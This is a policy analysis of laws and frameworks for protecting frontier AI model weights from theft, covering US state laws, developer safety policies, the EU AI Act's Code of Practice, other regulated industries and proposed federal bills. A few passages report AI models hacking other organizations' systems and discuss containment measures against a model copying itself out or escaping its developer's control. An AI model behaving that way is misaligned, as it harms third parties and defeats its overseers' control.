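In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write rules for it, including additional reporting requirements. The office could probably require developers to disclose how many people can read their weights. It would have more trouble justifying a limit on that number, because its rules must implement a law that is mostly about transparency.

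New York's original bill went further than California's law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) says the bill passed by the legislature required reasonable cybersecurity protections. The state could therefore have acted against a developer with poor security even if the developer had followed its own plan. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with language close to California's.

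### Thefts that developers don't have to report

The three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's weights and studies them, the developer does not have to report the theft unless it leads to one of the disasters the laws define. The bill that two US senators proposed in October 2026 would require large Pentagon AI contractors to report the theft itself within 72 hours.

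A state might instead learn of a weakness from an employee. California and Illinois protect staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. The law requires the developer to follow its own plan, so a security engineer could report that colleagues were bypassing the two-person approval required by the plan. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

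### Illinois's independent audits

California and New York both considered requiring audits but dropped the requirement. An earlier version of California's SB 53, analyzed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois is the first state to require audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

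Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do under CMMC and FedRAMP. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted version of any document the developer published with redactions. This access matters because all three laws let developers redact their plans to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Redactions can be legitimate, since publishing the exact limit on outgoing data would help a thief, but they also hide weak measures from the public. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on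 the developer's premises and may forbid copies.

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase comes from financial auditing, where such standards cover matters like independence and gathering evidence. They don't specify how many people should be able to read a weight file. The auditing firm must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in the *safety* of frontier models. An expert who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice about chemistry may not know how to test a hardware limit on outgoing data.

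Auditors therefore measure a developer mainly against its own plan. An auditor can easily test a promise of two-person approval for every transfer out of the weight enclave, but has to decide what the company meant if the plan promises "robust access controls".

### California's verifiers and auditor registry

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two more bills that create a system for outside evaluation without requiring developers to use it. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing how to measure them. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 1, 2028, to take steps toward selecting and regulating these bodies. It must also convene working groups to gather views on standards and procedures. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with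 standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, presented it as an answer to inaction in Washington. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, his office calls it the first framework of its kind in the nation. But the official summary describes duties for the agency and the verification bodies, not for developers.

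An early version of the law would have given developers a strong reason to have private organizations certify their models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A certifying organization's plan would also have had to address exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of a model out of its developer's systems. Neither provision appears in the summary of the final law. Without the presumption, developers have less reason to pay for verification, but a careless company can no longer use an easily obtained certificate to protect itself in court.

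As far as their texts and official descriptions show, none of these laws names a technical standard that an auditor must use to judge weight security. The three framework laws call for an explanation of how a plan incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but each developer chooses which to use and could cite NIST's SP 800-53, RAND's levels or something much less demanding. The registry's standards, as CIO Dive describes them, concern the auditor's conduct. SB 813 comes closest, because its working groups could eventually recommend a technical standard for weights.

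### Anthropic's changing commitments

The leading developers published safety policies before any state required them, and they revise them often, so the date of each version matters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* links a model's capabilities to the protection it needs. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3, the third level of its own scale, to Claude Opus 4. Its announcement described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The controls included two-person authorization for access to weights, a list of approved programs for staff computers, and limits on outgoing data. The policy also called for independent experts to test the defenses and for an audit of a sample of the controls.

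Eight days before that announcement, a revised policy had taken effect that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers ASL-3 had to protect against. The term covered anyone who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. That would include a researcher who accepts a competitor's bribe. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop such a researcher, so a developer could meet ASL-3 and fall short of SL3, despite the similar names. ASL-3 also excluded state hackers who specifically target Anthropic.

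Anthropic's 2025 policy required security against theft by states for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In it, Anthropic also pledged to pause if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what Anthropic thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the company's plans into a public roadmap of goals on which Anthropic grades its own progress. It also introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances.

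The new policy gives outsiders more information but fewer firm promises. The August 2026 risk report, for example, disclosed gaps in defenses against insiders and state hackers, which is more useful to a customer than a general assurance. But a company can miss its own goals without necessarily breaking a commitment.

A state may be unable to enforce a developer's best-known policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* for SB 53 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document. California can fine Anthropic for violating the compliance framework, but it could probably act on the scaling policy only indirectly, through SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

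### What other developers have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires security controls for any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold. These include access management, secure software development, monitoring and regular third-party audits. The framework doesn't specify a RAND level or how strong an attacker the controls should stop. It sets no security standard for the next threshold, "Critical", and says OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified one.

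Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND security levels for particular capabilities, so outsiders can look up which attackers each recommended level is meant to stop. The September 2025 version recommended SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. SL2 is designed to stop a lone professional hacker but not a criminal gang. Google's actual security may be much better than SL2.

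Meta and xAI wrote less about their security. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) said that only a core research team would have access to a high-risk model, with protections against hacking and theft. For the most dangerous models, it limited those protections to what was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) claimed enough security to stop a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state.

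| Developer and version | Attackers it claims to stop | Level or standard | Main limit of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Sophisticated non-state attackers | Its own ASL-3 | Excludes insiders with access and states that target it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No class named | Its own "High" controls | No measure of how strong the controls must be |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those matching the RAND level | SL2 to SL4, by capability | The levels are recommendations |
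| Meta, 2025 | No class named | None | Depends partly on commercial practicability |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | None | Doesn't claim to stop states |

These promises are hard to compare. xAI's claim sounds about as strong as Anthropic's, but Anthropic described particular controls that an auditor could test. Companies that cite a common scale also expose themselves to criticism that the others avoid. A reader might rank Google last because it recommended SL2, although OpenAI and Meta gave no level at all.

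### When a vague promise is safer

Suppose two developers each have 400 employees who can copy the weights. One developer's plan limits this access to 40 people, while the other's promises "appropriate access controls in line with industry practice". The first has broken its plan and may have to pay up to $1 million. The second can argue that it has done nothing wrong, although its weights are just as exposed. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise both companies to write the vaguer plan. New York's requirement for detail is the best safeguard against such plans, but no court has had to decide how much detail is enough.

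The first developer could also change its promise. Under all three laws, it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. It could raise the limit from 40 people to 500 and comply from then on, though it might still owe a fine for the earlier breach. If it had redacted the number on security grounds, the public might learn only that the limit had changed, though an Illinois auditor could see both figures.

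The approach still improves on purely voluntary policies. Before SB 53, a developer could quietly ignore a security promise that slowed a product launch, and the worst consequence was usually embarrassment. Ignoring a promise in the company's framework now violates state law. Falsely claiming to have kept it is another violation, unless the company made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

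Company-written plans can also change quickly. A developer that learns of a better way to compress stolen weights can tighten its limit on outgoing data the same week, whereas CMMC still uses a NIST revision from 2020. And a developer knows its own network better than a legislature does, so it can choose controls that fit. These are good reasons to let companies write the details, but not reasons for a state to avoid setting a minimum.

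Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that agencies should be able to identify the best practices in companies' commitments, turn them into standards and hold every developer to them. For example, if several plans require two people to approve a transfer of weights, an agency could make this compulsory for all developers. SB 53 gives no agency this power. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

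A minimum standard would also help developers that want to spend more on security than their competitors. Google DeepMind points out in its framework that one company's precautions do much less good if others don't adopt them, since a thief can go to the least protected developer with a similar model. Publishing the plans makes it easier for both customers and thieves to identify that developer.

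## The EU's security duty for general-purpose models

The US state laws mostly hold a developer to its own plan, while the European Union's AI Act sets a very short standard for the security itself. Article 55(1)(d) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American companies and those that never sell to a government.

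The Act doesn't define "adequate". Most of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules.

### Which models the duty covers

The duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws, but the developer can contest that presumption. Unlike the state laws, the Act has no revenue test, so it can cover a start-up with almost no sales.

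*Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Code's security rules, opens with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

Developers that released a model in the EU before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to bring it into compliance. For now, the Commission therefore has a stronger case over a company's newest model than over one from 2024, even if the weights of both are stored on the same server.

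Under the Code, developers should protect a model throughout its life, including during development. But the Act's obligations depend on putting a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research in the United States. That model could be the developer's strongest, and its weights could be the company's most valuable.

### Attackers in the draft and final Code

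Under the Code, a developer must set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defenses should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The developer must consider what its models can do now and may soon be able to do when setting the goal.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, required developers to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It also committed them to achieving higher goals, such as SL4 and SL5. The final Code, published on July 10, 2025, doesn't use RAND's levels. It mentions RAND's 2024 report only as an example of guidance that developers can compare their defenses with.

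The final wording gives developers considerable discretion, because a company below SL3, as OpenAI and Anthropic may be, can argue that its defenses are adequate against the attackers it has named. The March wording would have required the company to show that its security was equivalent to SL3.

The final Code doesn't name states among the attackers, but "other expected threat actors" could include them. Anthropic would have trouble arguing that it doesn't expect state hackers, since its own risk report discusses them. The company could still decide how skilled a state attacker to plan for, a question RAND designed its levels to settle.

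The March draft also covered training data, training code and "algorithmic insights". The final security commitment covers only models and their physical infrastructure, which matches the wording of Article 55. The commitment therefore largely excludes the theft of a valuable training method when no weights are taken.

### The Code's measures for weights

The Code lists 25 security objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. They range from filtering email to protecting weights in an accelerator's memory. The table shows those most directly related to theft.

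| Objective | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Account for every stored copy | An internal registry of all devices and locations that hold weights |
| Stop copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with an alert if someone tries it |
| Protect weights in storage and in transit | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a secure chip |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", which shields data inside the processor |
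| Limit access through software | Approval of only the people and programs that need it, checked at least every six months |
| Slow down a theft | Hardened interfaces, for example with a limit on output |
| Keep spies from being hired | Background checks on anyone who might get access to the weights |
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Sandboxes, which confine the model and the code it runs |

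The Code's list suits model weights better than the US contractor standards do. The registry would reveal stray copies on researchers' machines, and the contractor standards have no equivalent to the Code's rule for weights in use. The Code also counts the model itself as a possible insider threat.

Many of the measures are loose, however. The Code calls for a limit on how many people have direct access to the weights but gives no number. It doesn't list two-person approval for transfers. An employee who changes jobs the day after an access check could keep her access for six months, until the next check.

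Developers can also replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a company whose accelerators don't support confidential computing across a large training cluster could instead isolate the cluster, ban interactive sessions and run only signed programs. That might work just as well, but the company would have to justify the substitution in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Developers can also phase in their defenses as their models become more capable.

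The report must describe the Security Goal, the defenses and how they meet the goal. The company must submit it by the time it releases the model, although the AI Office can allow a short delay. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months if the models have changed. It can redact only what national security law requires. The AI Office therefore learns much more about a company's security than the public does from the plans under the state laws.

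The Code is weaker on independent checking. It calls for regular outside security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a developer that trusts its own security team could decide it doesn't need one. If it commissions a review, the report to the AI Office must include any available findings that confidentiality agreements allow it to share.

The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. Such breaches include the copying of weights out of the company. The state laws require a report of a weight theft only if it leads to death or injury.

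### The exception for published weights

The Code doesn't require a developer to protect a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense, since a thief has little reason to steal the weaker model. The exception also widens over time. If a company guards a model in January and someone releases a better one for download in June, the company can stop guarding its own.

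The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models. If a company could rely on average benchmark scores, as under the abandoned US export rule, it might not protect a model that is unusually good at hacking. The safer reading is that such a model's capabilities aren't inferior to those of free models, because a thief would gain something that no free model offers.

The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Publication doesn't end the developer's other duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open license doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the extra rules, such as those on risk assessment and incident reporting.

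### Signatories and holdouts

Signatories of the whole Code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also listed Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories in early 2026.

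Companies that didn't sign still have to obey the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they must demonstrate compliance by other means. Meta could, for example, show that it has implemented RAND's SL3 controls and submit the test results. But it would have to persuade the Commission that those controls are adequate, and it wouldn't have the legal certainty that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) says signatories get. Meta's 2025 framework limited some protections to what was commercially practicable, a qualification that Article 55 doesn't contain.

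Signing the Code is also weak evidence that a company has the listed defenses. In the same FAQ, the Commission accepts that signatories may need time to implement the Code fully and gives the cybersecurity measures as its example. The Code is also temporary. Once the EU publishes an official technical standard, called a harmonised standard, developers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers.

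### Powers since August 2026

The security duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. The EU has since postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the power to fine providers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2, 2026.

The Commission would normally begin with a formal request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can also demand measures to reduce risk and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model,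 as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3 percent figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. Losing access to the EU market could cost even more.

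The AI Office is small for this work. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Those 40 people have to deal with every kind of AI risk, not only the theft of weights. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone.

### The first questions to developers

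The Commission used its new powers within a month. On August 26, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had hacked into other organizations' systems.

It isn't clear how many of these companies had to answer questions about security. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and another about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring. If so, the security questions may have gone to only a few developers. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, which must be too late for at least some of them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that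 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received no requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

The Commission hasn't published the questions. Mondaq says they concern protection against physical, human and AI-related risks, which would include weight theft. But the incidents that prompted them involved models attacking others, so the Commission may care more about whether developers can contain their models than about who can copy the weights.

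By October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48, which notes that a request doesn't imply a violation. That month, AWP reported that the Commission had sought information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks. On November 24, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) again reported that the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents. No fine, market restriction or public finding of inadequate weight security appears to have followed by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) describes criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement, though three months is a short time for a first investigation.

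### Inspecting weights in the United States

If the AI Office doubts a developer's claim that only 40 people can read a weight file stored in Virginia, it can demand the access list, the logs and any reports by outside testers, wherever the company keeps them. The Commission can fine the company if it lies.

Checking the answer in person is much harder. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Evaluators can use an API to test what a model can do, but not to learn who can copy its weights. Source code might reveal a flaw in the software that approves transfers, but someone has to visit the building to find out whether a technician could walk out with a storage drive. The Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't expressly let the Commission enter a data center, and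 EU officials couldn't carry out a forced inspection in the United States without US consent.

The Commission can still press a company to accept a visit, because it can penalize one that fails to prove its security is adequate. That threat works best against companies that earn a lot in Europe, and it is awkward to carry out because withdrawing a leading American model would hurt European businesses that depend on it. In July 2026, just before the powers took effect, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described the Commission as relying on negotiated access to such models.

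Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of how little the EU could require of developers before August. In the spring, the Commission met the company four or five times without getting access, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen said that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August.

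The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models. The tests would help it judge how dangerous a model is, and so how much protection its weights need, but they wouldn't measure how well the developer protects its own copy. As with early access for the US government, any copy of the weights sent to Europe would also need protection. When Politico asked in the spring how the Commission would secure its access to models, a spokesperson said it would take the necessary precautions but gave no details.

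## Mandatory standards in hazardous industries and proposals for federal AI law

European officials can't send inspectors into a data center in Virginia, but a US agency could if Congress gave it the power. Federal law has already required electric utilities, chemical plants and nuclear plants to meet security standards, whether or not they sold anything to the government. Several proposals from 2026 would bring AI developers under federal oversight too, but they contain far less detail about security than the rules for those industries.

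### The electric grid

In 1965, a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. The government recommended voluntary reliability measures, and the industry formed the group now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write them. NERC couldn't enforce its standards, and some companies didn't fully follow them, according to a RAND report by Mitch and colleagues that compares security regimes across several industries. NERC itself asked for legal backing.

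The largest blackout in the electric grid's history began in 2003 when power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the grid's reliability standards enforceable. The industry still drafts them through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve them. FERC can reject a draft or order NERC to produce a new one, but it can't write the text itself.

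Many of the security rules are specific. For its more important systems, a utility must check for new security updates at least every 35 days and cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. NERC's regional bodies audit the most important operators about every three years. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

Making the grid's standards mandatory didn't solve every security problem. A review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the standards didn't fully cover the practices that a leading standards organization recommends, a predictable risk when companies draft their own rules. Some utilities also broke the rules for years. In 2019 a group of related companies agreed to pay $10 million for 127 security violations.

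Utilities had an unusually strong reason to want rules for one another, because one company's failure can black out its neighbors. AI developers have less reason, since a theft from one mostly harms that developer and the public. If they lobby for enforcement, it will probably be to avoid spending more on security than their competitors.

### Chemical plants

More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials worried that terrorists might blow up such a site or steal chemicals from it to make a weapon. Congress authorized the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, before any attack of that kind had happened.

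The program had 18 standards, each describing a result the site had to achieve. One required a site to deter theft of dangerous chemicals, and another required it to prevent sabotage through its computers. The company chose the fences, cameras or software and described them in a security plan. Federal inspectors visited the site to see whether the plan met the standards for the site's risk tier. The law barred the government from rejecting a plan for lacking a particular measure. If a company didn't comply, the government could fine it for each day of the violation or order the site to stop operating.

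This flexibility made the plans slow to review, because officials had to judge each combination of measures separately. The government took about five years to approve its first plan. In 2013, GAO estimated that reviewing the plans already waiting could take another seven to nine years, though the pace later improved. Mitch and colleagues cite a review which found that officials had not updated the program's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and that some companies considered the standards irrelevant to them.

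The program's legal authority expired in July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could no longer enforce the standards. Companies also lost the ability to have the government check workers' names against its terrorist watch list, which private employers can't do themselves. A company that had spent heavily on security could keep its security measures, but it no longer had any assurance that its competitors would keep theirs.

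### Nuclear plants

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a license to operate a commercial nuclear reactor in the United States. Security is a condition of that license because a release of radioactive material could harm people outside the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator, order changes, or suspend or revoke the license. Revocation is a serious threat because a plant earns nothing while it is closed.

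The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells nuclear plant operators which attackers they must be able to stop. Its "design basis threat" includes a well-armed group with possible help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The exact numbers and weapons are secret. This is the closest any US regime comes to RAND's Security Levels, which are also defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop. The NRC also sets many specific requirements for barriers, guards and staff screening. It stations inspectors at each plant, and a team stages a mock attack there at least every three years.

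The method depends on choosing the right attackers. In 2006, GAO found that after the industry objected, the NRC had removed some weapons from the threat its staff had proposed. GAO warned that this made it look as if the NRC had based the threat on what companies thought they could reasonably defend against. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if it had to decide how skilled the state hackers are that a developer should be able to stop.

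Even resident inspectors can miss obvious failures. In 2007, a guard at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had earlier received a warning about sleeping guards but passed it to the plant's operator, which found no evidence. The NRC eventually fined the operator $65,000.

Federal rules also exempt nuclear operators from protecting their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because that is the military's job. A mandate at SL4 or SL5 would require AI developers to withstand foreign intelligence services, which is something Congress and the NRC never required of nuclear operators. Such a mandate might be reasonable only if the government shared the work.

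### What RAND's comparison can support

Mitch and colleagues say they studied seven US regimes, although their overview lists eight. Besides the grid, chemical and nuclear rules, the list includes rules for defense contractors, classified work, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

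The interviews mainly covered which security measures developers find hard and how the government could help. The case for mandatory rules therefore rests mostly on the comparison of existing regimes.

RAND identified four elements of a working regime from that comparison (requirements, verification, enforcement and institutional capacity). Compliance suffered when any of them was weak. The grid standards lacked enforcement until 2005. Regulators had the power to enforce the health-records rules but too few investigators to do it. The number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and data breaches rose substantially.

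The study provides much less evidence on whether compliance prevents attacks. The researchers found little public data on how secure the regulated companies are, so they couldn't determine which approach protects best. They looked mainly at US regimes, spoke to few current employees of AI developers, and had trouble recruiting federal experts because a new administration was taking office. They also warn against copying any of the older regimes wholesale, because some features were political compromises.

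### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

Standards can be prescriptive, specifying the measures a developer must take, or outcome-based, specifying the result it must achieve. For model weights, a prescriptive rule might limit direct access to 40 people and require two of them to approve each transfer out of the weight enclave. An outcome-based rule might require that no single employee be able to copy the weights.

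An inspector can check the prescriptive rule with an access list and a test transfer, though the company could comply and still be exposed if an administrator's account bypasses the approval software. The outcome-based rule forbids that bypass even if nobody anticipated it, and lets a developer use a better method as soon as one exists. But to enforce it, the inspector must understand the whole system well enough to say whether one employee could defeat it.

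Mitch and colleagues found prescriptive rules mostly where a failure would be serious or where companies use similar equipment. They describe a third type, risk-informed standards, and many regimes combine several types. A combination also seems right for protecting model weights. A regulator could require a few measures that nearly every expert supports, such as an inventory of every copy, and for the rest specify only the outcome that developers must achieve. The chemical program shows that outcome-based rules need reviewers who can work quickly, and the NRC's example shows that someone has to test the result.

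### RAND's mandatory regime for developers

Besides its plan to authorize developers that sell to federal agencies, the same RAND report outlines a mandatory regime. Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department with authority over every developer of a high-risk general-purpose model.

A developer would register its model and assess its own security. The institute would assign the model to a risk tier based on the computation used to train it, and the developer would submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors would then visit. The requirements would mix prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed rules, draw on NIST standards if suitable ones exist, and include goals for protection against nation-states.

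Oversight would continue after approval, with regular audits, incident reports and quarterly risk reports. The institute would also protect whistleblowers and arrange its own penetration tests, in which government teams try to break in. If a team succeeded, the institute could demand a repair plan, then impose rising fines and finally suspend the developer's operations. It could also publish the failure, ideally after the developer had fixed the vulnerability.

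RAND compares this regime with two weaker ones. In an industry-led program, developers would form a consortium, agree on standards, hire outside auditors and list certified companies in a public registry. A company could lose its certificate but not its right to operate. Under self-regulation, developers would choose their own security measures, with voluntary government help such as threat intelligence and staff vetting.

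| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | High | High | High |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The researchers based these ratings on judgment rather than measurement. For the first row, they also assumed an institute with enough money and skilled staff, which the chemical program lacked in its early years.

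Industry certification has worked for payment cards, where a consortium developed security standards to combat fraud. But card companies can fine a shop that ignores the standards, or stop it from taking cards. An AI consortium would have no comparable power over a developer that left. Cloud providers and chip makers might enforce certification by refusing to serve uncertified developers, but they would be turning away some of their largest customers.

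### Weight theft in the FRONTIER Act

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to two committees. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

The July text, published as Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), counts accessing, modifying, or copying out model weights without authorization as a "critical safety incident". Unlike the state laws, the bill doesn't require a death or injury, so the government would hear about a theft while there was still time to limit the damage.

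The FRONTIER Act's effect on weight security would depend on a later rule. Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. The official could require every plan to protect weights against criminals and insiders and name RAND's SL3 controls as one way to do it, or could only list the subjects a plan must cover, as the states do. The summary calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which would help a developer challenge a detailed rule in court.

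The Under Secretary would also license private verification organizations to review developers. The government could presumably revoke the license of an organization that approved weak security. Neither FedRAMP's customers nor Illinois has quite the same power over auditors.

The penalties are much larger than those under state law. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation, puts them at up to $1 million per violation per day for most breaches. A developer that failed to implement a required measure for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

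The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Poor security might not qualify, because the government would have to show that the danger was imminent. A thief could use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe, but poorly protected weights can go years without being stolen.

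### The Great American AI Act

Most of these ideas come from the *Great American AI Act*, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4. The draft defines an AI model as the set of weights itself. Its auditors would check whether a developer complies and whether the developer's plan is adequate. Unlike the auditors in Illinois, they could therefore object to a plan that commits the developer to too little.

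Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would undergo audits every six months, and that auditors would have full access to their records, staff and systems. The audit and transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Because Congress did not renew the chemical program, a developer planning a secure data center that takes three years to build might reasonably wonder whether the duties would still apply when it was finished.

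The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, $100 million a year to evaluate AI systems and develop security standards. The standards would be voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An auditor could use them to judge whether a developer's security is adequate, but the developer could reply that the law doesn't require it to follow them.

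### Other federal proposals

An earlier Senate bill, which expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, addressed cybersecurity more directly. Its text on GovInfo contains a section headed "Cybersecurity standards for covered frontier artificial intelligence model developers" and another on penalties.

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a bipartisan House bill from 2025, takes a voluntary approach. It would have the National Security Agency write a playbook for defending advanced AI, including model weights, against theft by foreign adversaries. Congress gave the agency a very similar task in Section 6601 of the 2026 defense act, so the bill would now add little.

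Anthropic has drafted an AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and accept regular outside reviews. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Theft by people isn't on that list, so the judge probably couldn't block a model just because its weights were poorly secured.

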